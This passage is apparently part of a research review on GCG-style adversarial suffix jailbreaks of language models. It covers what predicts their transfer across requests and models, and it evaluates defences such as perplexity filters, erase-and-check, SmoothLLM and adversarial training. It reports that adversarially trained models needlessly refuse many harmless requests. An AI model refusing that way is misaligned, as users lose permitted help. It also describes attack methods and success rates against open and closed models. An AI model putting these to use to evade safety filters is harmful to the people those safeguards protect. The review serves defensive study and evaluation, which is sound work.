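Meade and colleagues also optimised suffixes on the preference-trained models and found no consistent transfer from these either. This is weaker evidence about transfer, because many of the suffixes barely worked even on the models they were optimised on. Those optimised on Llama-2-13B-Chat gained an average of four percentage points on that model, or one request out of 25. Two of the three suffixes optimised jointly on both Llama 2 models produced no harmful replies from either. The searches were limited to 24 hours, and other groups have had much more success against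 Llama 2. The failure of the Vicuna suffixes to transfer is better evidence, since GCG works reliably on Vicuna.

### What predicts transfer

Ball and colleagues found that a suffix's push against the refusal direction best predicted its success on new requests. With the other measurements at their average, an increase of one standard deviation in this push multiplied the odds of success by about 21 on Qwen 2.5 and about three on Llama 3.2. On Vicuna, the request mattered more than the suffix, and requests that lay further along the refusal direction before the suffix was added were harder to jailbreak.

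Ball and colleagues tested the explanation by adding a reward for this push to GCG's loss on Llama 3.2. The share of suffix-request pairs that succeeded rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting, but fell below 1.4% when the reward was too strong. The direction of the effect supports their explanation, though the gain is small.

These results mostly concern transfer between requests on one model. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama 3.2, perhaps because a suffix has to push harder to work on a model that refuses more firmly. How hard a Llama 3.2 suffix pushed also predicted whether it would work on Qwen. Too few Qwen suffixes worked on Llama 3.2 to find any pattern.

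Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) offer a broader explanation of transfer between models in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests and generated ten replies to each of the resulting 10,329 prompts on 20 open models. They define a jailbreak's strength as the judge's average score for the ten replies, and its success as the highest score. If one reply scores 0.9 and the other nine score zero, the strength is 0.09 and the success is 0.9.

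They measured the similarity of two models with 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others with the closest internal states in each model, then calculated

similarity = (neighbour pairs found in both models) / (neighbour pairs found in either).

Suppose they had used only two neighbours. One model placed "how to make lemonade" closest to "how to make tea" and "how to make jam", while the other placed it closest to "how to make tea" and "where lemons grow". The models share one of the three distinct neighbours, so the similarity for this prompt is 1/3.

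Jailbreaks that were strong on a source model were more likely to succeed on a target model, and strength predicted success better when the two models were similar. The predictions were never poor for very similar models, but their quality varied widely for dissimilar ones. Prediction quality here means how well strength on the source separates the jailbreaks that work on the target from those that don't, so it can be high even when few jailbreaks transfer.

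Angell and colleagues then changed the similarity directly by training one model to imitate another's replies to harmless requests, mixed with its own refusals of harmful ones. The two models became more similar, and jailbreaks found on the imitator worked better on the model it imitated. This supports the suggestion by Zou and colleagues that GCG's suffixes did well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna was trained on GPT-3.5's outputs. The experiment is better evidence than the correlation, although most of the 33 methods are not token edits.

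Gibberish suffixes may be more fragile than other jailbreaks. *Snare* (2026), which proposes a defence, reports that suffixes optimised on a model largely stopped working after the model was trained further with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. Such a light change should leave the model very similar to the original. But if the training was part of the defence, the result may not apply to ordinary updates.

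Using more varied source models seems to help. In the RAILS experiments, adding models with different tokenizers raised the success rate on GPT-4 from 12.2% to 22.0%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 41 requests, which would mean the increase was only four successes. RAILS can easily combine models with different tokenizers because it needs only a loss from each, not gradients. *SALSA* (2026) trains a suffix generator on examples found on several open models. It reports good transfer and argues that successful suffixes share a common structure, but an earlier generator's results on GPT-4o depended heavily on which models had supplied its examples.

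### Transfer to newer models

A suffix that the recent *TAO-Attack* optimised on Vicuna succeeded 82% of the time on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, but had low success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models. High transfer to GPT-3.5 therefore doesn't reliably predict transfer to other closed models.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) provides the most direct test on newer models. It optimised GCG suffixes on Qwen3-4B, either for one task or for many, and tried them on seven other models, using only cases in which the attack had worked on Qwen3-4B.

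| Target model | Suffix for one task | Suffix for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

The suffixes kept some of their effect within the Qwen family, even on a model about 60 times as large, and lost nearly all of it on other models. This fits the results on model similarity. The task was prompt injection, though, so the figures don't directly measure how often these models would answer a harmful request. The suffixes also came from a single small model, and suffixes from a more varied set of models might have transferred better.

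Other evidence on GPT-5 is less direct. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) reports that every earlier attack tested on GPT-5 scored zero, while its own method, which searches for coherent prompts with a suitable meaning, scored 18.67%. The paper treated attacks that need a model's weights as inapplicable to closed models, so the zeros are little evidence of how GCG suffixes optimised on other models would perform on GPT-5.

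These models can still be vulnerable to other attacks even when token edits transfer poorly to them. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) took the 40 most successful simulated conversations found on an open model and replayed them unchanged on closed ones. They worked at high rates on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. On Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, they produced clearly harmful replies in 17.5% and 15.0% of cases. Perhaps because the conversations are ordinary readable text, they depend less on the details of one model than a string of gibberish does.

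## Defences and the edits they assume

Every defence against token edits depends on an assumption about them. A perplexity filter relies on the edited text looking unnatural, and erase-and-check relies on the attacker only adding tokens. SmoothLLM relies on adversarial tokens failing when a few characters change, and adversarial training on new attacks resembling the ones used in training. A defence can work very well on edits that fit its assumption and still fail on others.

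### Unnatural text: perplexity filters

A perplexity filter rejects any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain AdvBench request. They also tried a windowed filter, which checks ten tokens at a time so that a long fluent passage can't hide a short stretch of gibberish. On five models, the whole-prompt filter rejected at least 99% of GCG prompts and the windowed filter rejected all of them.

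The filters also rejected harmless prompts. On average, the plain filter flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, the windowed filter rejects about 89 harmless prompts for every attack. Jain and colleagues call this untenable for a filter that discards prompts, and suggest passing flagged prompts to another defence instead. A single typo can raise a false alarm. In an example from Abad Rocamora and colleagues, "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137 and "This film is goodd" has a perplexity of 1,045.

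Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, reduced the false alarms by considering a prompt's length as well as its perplexity. They generated 20 GCG suffixes for each of 67 requests and measured perplexity with GPT-2. Every resulting prompt scored above 200, and nearly 90% scored above 1,000. But some of their roughly 175,000 ordinary prompts scored ten times as high as the attacks, especially those with code, mathematics or languages other than English. Many of these high-scoring prompts were very short, whereas a GCG prompt is long because the suffix is added to a full request.

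A classifier trained on both perplexity and length caught 355 of the 359 GCG prompts in the test set. Its overall scores imply only one or two false alarms among roughly 26,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts came from the same collections as the training data, so the false alarm rate would probably be higher on real traffic.

Perplexity filters assume that an attack contains improbable text, so readable attacks can pass them. AutoDAN and GCD kept their full success rates under perplexity limits that stopped every GCG suffix, and Alon and Kamfonas's classifier missed all 23 handwritten jailbreaks in its test set. The filter did make the search harder for GCG. When Jain and colleagues made GCG minimise perplexity as well, only 20% of its prompts passed the windowed filter even at the point where the attack worked no better than the plain request. This reflects GCG's limits more than the filter's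 strength, because later searches handled both aims at once.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, look for a sudden change in the prompt rather than a high average. At each token, they measure the entropy of the model's next-token prediction, which is low when the model is nearly certain and high when many tokens are about equally likely. The system message supplies the normal level. The detector, CPD, converts each entropy in the user's text to a standard score z and keeps a running total:

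S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k).

The detector raises an alarm when its running total of token scores crosses a threshold. One odd token has little effect on the total, but several in a row add up. With k = 0 and scores of 0.5, −1, 1.5 and 2, the total goes from 0.5 to 0, since it can't fall below zero, and then to 1.5 and 3.5.

CPD did better than windowed perplexity on all six models tested, using 1,012 attacks, some of them fluent, and an equal number of harmless prompts. Its alarms fell inside the suffix 79.6% of the time, compared with 17% to 46% for windowed perplexity. CPD is still far from reliable, since its F1 score on Llama-2-7B, which balances missed attacks against false alarms, was 0.82 out of 1.

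Alshaalan and Rodrigues also tested CPD as a gate that decides which prompts go to Llama Guard, a slower safety classifier. In mostly harmless traffic, this cut the number of calls to Llama Guard by 17% to 22% without making detection worse.

### Added tokens: erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check, which, unlike perplexity filters, offers a guarantee against suffixes that nobody has tried yet. The method runs a safety filter, which labels text as harmful or safe, on the prompt and on shortened versions of it. It rejects the prompt if the filter labels any of them harmful.

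Suppose a toy filter should reject questions about tea, and an attacker adds three tokens to make "how to brew tea lamp !! seven". Erasing one, two and three tokens from the end gives "how to brew tea lamp !!", "how to brew tea lamp" and "how to brew tea". The last of these is the original request. If the filter flags that text, the method rejects the prompt, whatever the three added tokens were. In general, for a request P, a suffix a and a maximum of d erased tokens:

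if the filter flags P and a has at most d tokens, erase-and-check flags P + a.

The same argument covers tokens inserted elsewhere, provided that one of the shortened texts is always the original request. The number of texts to check grows quickly, though. For a 12-token request with 20 adversarial tokens, the counts are:

| Place of the adversarial tokens | What the method erases | Texts to check |
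|---|---|---|
| Suffix | The last 1 to 20 tokens | 21 |
| One inserted block | Every run of 1 to 20 adjacent tokens | 451 |
| Scattered | Every set of up to 20 tokens | About 4.1 billion |

Checking for scattered tokens would take 47 days at a millisecond per check. Using DistilBERT, a small classifier trained for the purpose, Kumar and colleagues could check a prompt for a block of 30 tokens in 0.3 seconds, but checking for six scattered tokens took 28 seconds.

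Because of this guarantee, researchers can measure worst-case accuracy without running an attack, by testing the filter on the plain requests. Llama 2, prompted to act as the filter, flagged 92% of the AdvBench requests, so erase-and-check catches at least 92% of them whatever suffix of up to d tokens an attacker adds. DistilBERT flagged all 120 requests in its test set, though its training examples also came from AdvBench.

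Harmless prompts have no such guarantee, and each extra check can raise a false alarm. Cutting "How do I steal the show at a wedding?" after four words leaves "How do I steal", which could look harmful. Kumar and colleagues trained DistilBERT on shortened harmless prompts to prevent such mistakes. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the method accepted about 98% of harmless prompts with DistilBERT and 97% with Llama 2. ChatGPT wrote these prompts, so they may be easier to classify than real users' prompts.

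The guarantee covers only the chosen kind of edit, which is its main weakness. In a test by Jeong and colleagues, the suffix version stopped every GCG attack but let through 52% of SlotGCG's, which spread the tokens over several slots. No version covers a replaced word or a reworded request, because erasing tokens can't restore the original text. The guarantee also holds only if the filter flags the plain request. Within those limits, it holds against an attacker with unlimited computation and full knowledge of the defence.

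*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) derives a certificate for replaced tokens. The defence hides random tokens from the model's attention instead of deleting them, so every remaining token keeps its original position.

When a guarantee isn't necessary, checking fewer texts can be enough. Kumar and colleagues used GCG to attack the DistilBERT classifier, and with 20 adversarial tokens the classifier alone missed every harmful prompt. Checking a random 30% of the shortened texts brought detection back above 90%. Only one of the 20 shortened texts is the original request, and a 30% sample includes it 30% of the time. Most of the detections must therefore have come from texts that still contained part of the suffix, so removing a few tokens was usually enough to break the attack.

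### Fragile tokens: paraphrasing and SmoothLLM

Rewriting the prompt is a simple way to exploit this fragility. Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before the model received it. GCG's success rate fell from 79% to 5% on Vicuna and from 96% to 33% on Guanaco, close to the rates for requests without the attack suffix. On Alpaca, which answered 95% of requests even without the suffix, it fell only to 88%, since paraphrasing can't make a model refuse requests it never learned to refuse. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of answers to ordinary prompts by 10% to 15%.

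Another defence randomly splits tokens into smaller pieces, which leaves the text unchanged. At the best setting, this lowered GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 79% to 52%, but it made the model slightly more likely to answer harmful requests that had no suffix.

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, changed characters instead. Altering 10% of the characters in a GCG suffix cut its success rate from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1% for some types of alteration. One altered copy can still fail to stop an attack, so SmoothLLM uses several:

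1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly alter q% of the characters in each.
2. Run the model on every copy and have a judge label each reply as harmful or not.
3. Take a majority vote and return one of the replies that agree with it.

The defence alters the whole prompt because it doesn't know where the adversarial tokens are. If each copy produces a safe reply with probability α, and N is odd, the chance of a safe majority is

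Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)^(N−t),

where the sum runs over t from (N + 1)/2 to N, and C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N.

Suppose a prompt has 20 characters, half of them in the suffix, and SmoothLLM changes two characters in each copy. If changing any one suffix character breaks the attack, α is the chance that at least one change falls in the suffix:

α = 1 − (10/20 × 9/19) = 0.76.

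The vote is then safe 91% of the time with five copies and 97% with 11. But if the attack fails only when two suffix characters change, α is 0.24, and the vote is safe 9% of the time with five copies and 3% with 11. Voting amplifies whichever outcome is more likely, so extra copies help only when each one is more likely than not to break the attack.

When the defence swapped characters in more than six copies of the prompt, GCG succeeded less than 1% of the time on both Vicuna and Llama 2. Even two copies with 10% of the characters changed reduced its success rate to 13.9% on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama 2. The defence was much weaker against PAIR, which rewrites the request in readable language. It only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, probably because an ordinary sentence is still understandable with a few typos.

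However, typos make models somewhat less accurate on ordinary questions. With 5% of the characters changed and 20 copies, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Each answer also takes N runs of the model. Robey and colleagues point out that 20 runs are very few compared with the 256,000 candidate tests in a full GCG run, but the provider has to repeat them for every prompt, while an attacker runs the search once.

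SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes that an attack always works with fewer than k changed characters and always fails with k or more. Real attacks become less successful gradually as more characters are changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) therefore allows an altered suffix to keep working with a small probability ε, which it estimates from attack data. This is more realistic, but the estimate may not hold for a different attack or model, and the paper tested only models with seven billion parameters.

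*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) calculated how large an edit several such defences can provably withstand. SmoothLLM's certified margin against suffixes averaged 5.26 characters. Methods that randomly mask whole tokens reached 6.57 tokens, and those that randomly replace them reached 6.41. The GCG suffixes that Robey and colleagues collected on Llama 2 averaged 95 characters, so this analysis cannot guarantee most of SmoothLLM's measured success against GCG.

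A later test by Jeong and colleagues also gave much worse results for SmoothLLM, which let through 22% to 44% of GCG attacks, depending on the type of alteration, and 76% to 86% of SlotGCG attacks. Their search could continue after the defence had blocked a prompt, which gave the attack more chances than a suffix optimised once against an undefended model. Robey and colleagues had tried adapting GCG to their defence and found the adapted attack no stronger, so the two studies disagree about how much a more persistent attacker can gain.

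### Familiar attacks: adversarial training

Filters and altered copies leave the model as it is. Adversarial training changes the weights, so that the model itself refuses edited requests. It solves a problem with two levels:

minimise over the weights the average of [ max over permitted edits of the training loss ].

In adversarial training, the inner step searches for an edit that makes the model comply with a harmful request, and the outer step trains the model to refuse the edited prompt. The loss usually has three parts, which make harmful replies less likely, make refusals more likely, and keep ordinary text about as likely as before.

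The search for attacks to train on is the slow part of adversarial training. Fewer than ten gradient steps are enough for image classifiers, but GCG can take more than an hour per prompt. Jain and colleagues avoided this search by training on harmful prompts written by people. This hardly helped, and GCG still succeeded on at least 95% of requests. When they also trained the model away from the harmful replies, it ended up repeating "cannot" or "harm" in answer to most instructions.

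*MIXAT* compares several later versions of adversarial training on Zephyr-7B. R2D2 trains on GCG suffixes that it keeps updating as the model changes. CAT replaces the token search with a small shift in the request's embeddings, which takes only a few gradient steps. MixAT first has a language model paraphrase the request persuasively, then shifts the paraphrase's embeddings. A variant that needs more compute adds GCG suffixes to 10% of the training examples.

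In the table, "any attack" counts a request as broken if at least one of seven approaches worked, including GCG, handwritten jailbreaks and the plain request. The "harmless answered" column comes from XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests designed to reveal needless refusals.

| Training | GCG success | Any attack | Harmless answered | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 100% | 98.8% | none |
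| R2D2 (tokens) | 0% | 77.5% | 33.6% | $192 |
| CAT (embeddings) | 12.5% | 67.5% | 50.0% | $20 |
| MixAT (paraphrases and embeddings) | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% | $11 |
| MixAT with GCG | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% | $80 |

(The paper's text gives 12.5% instead of 15.0% for MixAT against any attack.)

R2D2 stopped every GCG attack, but persuasive paraphrases still worked on 65.0% of requests, so training on one kind of edit gave little protection from another. CAT's protection did transfer somewhat, cutting GCG's success rate from 85.0% to 12.5% without training on adversarial suffixes. The test used only 40 HarmBench requests, so each request counts for 2.5 percentage points. Small differences in the table therefore mean little, but the gap between 67.5% and 15.0% is too large to be chance.

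Preparing all of MixAT's attacks in advance on the original model, instead of updating them during training, raised the "any attack" rate on Llama-3-8B from 25.0% to 52.5%. The model had apparently learned to resist those particular prompts without becoming much harder to attack with new ones.

The most serious drawback is needless refusal. Llama-3-8B answered 98.0% of harmless XSTest requests without MixAT but only 40.0% with it. Its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell only from 60.8% to 59.1%, so measuring usefulness by knowledge questions alone would miss most of the damage. Part of MixAT's apparent robustness may also come from refusing anything that resembles a harmful request, even when the request is harmless.

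MixAT trains LoRA weights that are separate from the original model, so the provider can scale them down after training. On Zephyr-7B, using them at between half and full strength kept good robustness with little loss of usefulness. This lets a provider choose a compromise between the two, but it doesn't remove the trade-off.

### Laboratory tests and layered protection

Published attack success rates for defences usually come from attacks designed before the defence existed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers describe current gradient-based attacks as "still unreliable" and generally recommend methods that search in text directly. If they are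 right, withstanding GCG is weak evidence that a defence works, even against the kind of edit GCG makes.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind continuously tests Gemini models with automated attacks. These attacks plant instructions in emails or documents to try to make the model leak private data. The simulated attacker sees the model's replies and, in some tests, its output probabilities, but not its weights. The results therefore help in assessing attacks from outside the company, but they don't show how Gemini would withstand a search that uses its own gradients.

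Shi and colleagues report that adversarial training made Gemini harder to attack without noticeably harming its other abilities. Models trained with MixAT, by contrast, refused many requests needlessly, but the tasks are different. A model can ignore an instruction hidden in an email and still do what the user asked, whereas a model trained to refuse harmful requests has to decide whether to help the user at all.

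They don't consider training alone sufficient, because nobody can list every possible attack. They recommend protection at every level, from the model through the application to the hardware that runs it. Suppose a filter misses 10% of attacks, and the model would comply with 10% of all attacks without the filter. If the two failures are independent, only 1% of attacks succeed. But if the prompts that evade the filter are also the ones that work best on the model, the rate could be as high as 10%. Combining defences with different assumptions makes shared failures less likely. Llama Guard 3, for instance, missed 16% of GCG attacks and 16% of SlotGCG attacks in the test by Jeong and colleagues, so spreading the tokens didn't help the attacker get past it.

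### What a robustness claim should state

A claim that a model is robust should first state which edits the attacker can make. "Robust to GCG" could cover only suffixes or tokens in any position, and it usually doesn't cover changes to the request itself. The claim should also state the edit budget and its unit, since five characters and five tokens are very different amounts of text. If the attacker has to keep the text plausible, the claim should define plausibility by a limit that others can reproduce, such as the limit on rare token pairs that Boreiko and colleagues propose.

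Full access includes the weights of both the model and any filter in front of it, but an attacker may know only the model's. Jain and colleagues consider less than full access more realistic for commercial services, where the provider keeps both sets of weights secret, and treat robustness to full access as an aspiration.

They also want to limit the attacker's computation, and allowed 513,000 model evaluations in their own tests. They argue that a defence is valuable if it greatly increases the computation an attack needs. Nasr and colleagues instead assume an attacker with a lot of computation, because they want to know whether a defence works at all. They don't consider a defence secure in the cryptographic sense if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day. Reporting attack success at several computation limits would serve both purposes by showing how quickly protection declines as the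 limit rises.

A claim that a defence works should also state the judge used and the number of replies drawn per prompt. When SmoothLLM changed too many characters, models often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and some judges counted this as a successful attack. *MIXAT* drew ten replies per prompt and found that raising the randomness hardly changed the average attack success rate but made at least one harmful reply more likely.

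MixAT's result against GCG could then be reported as 5 successes on 40 HarmBench requests, using 500 rounds of suffix search with full access to Zephyr-7B's weights. A complete report would also give the suffix length, the number of candidates per round, the judge and the number of replies. With only 40 requests, the attack's true success rate against MixAT could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 27%, and R2D2's score of zero is compatible with a true rate of about 7%.

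Erase-and-check's guarantee holds for every suffix up to a stated length, so a claim about this defence doesn't have to specify the attacker's access or computation. It still has to include which safety filter was used and the share of harmful requests that the filter detects when no suffix is added.
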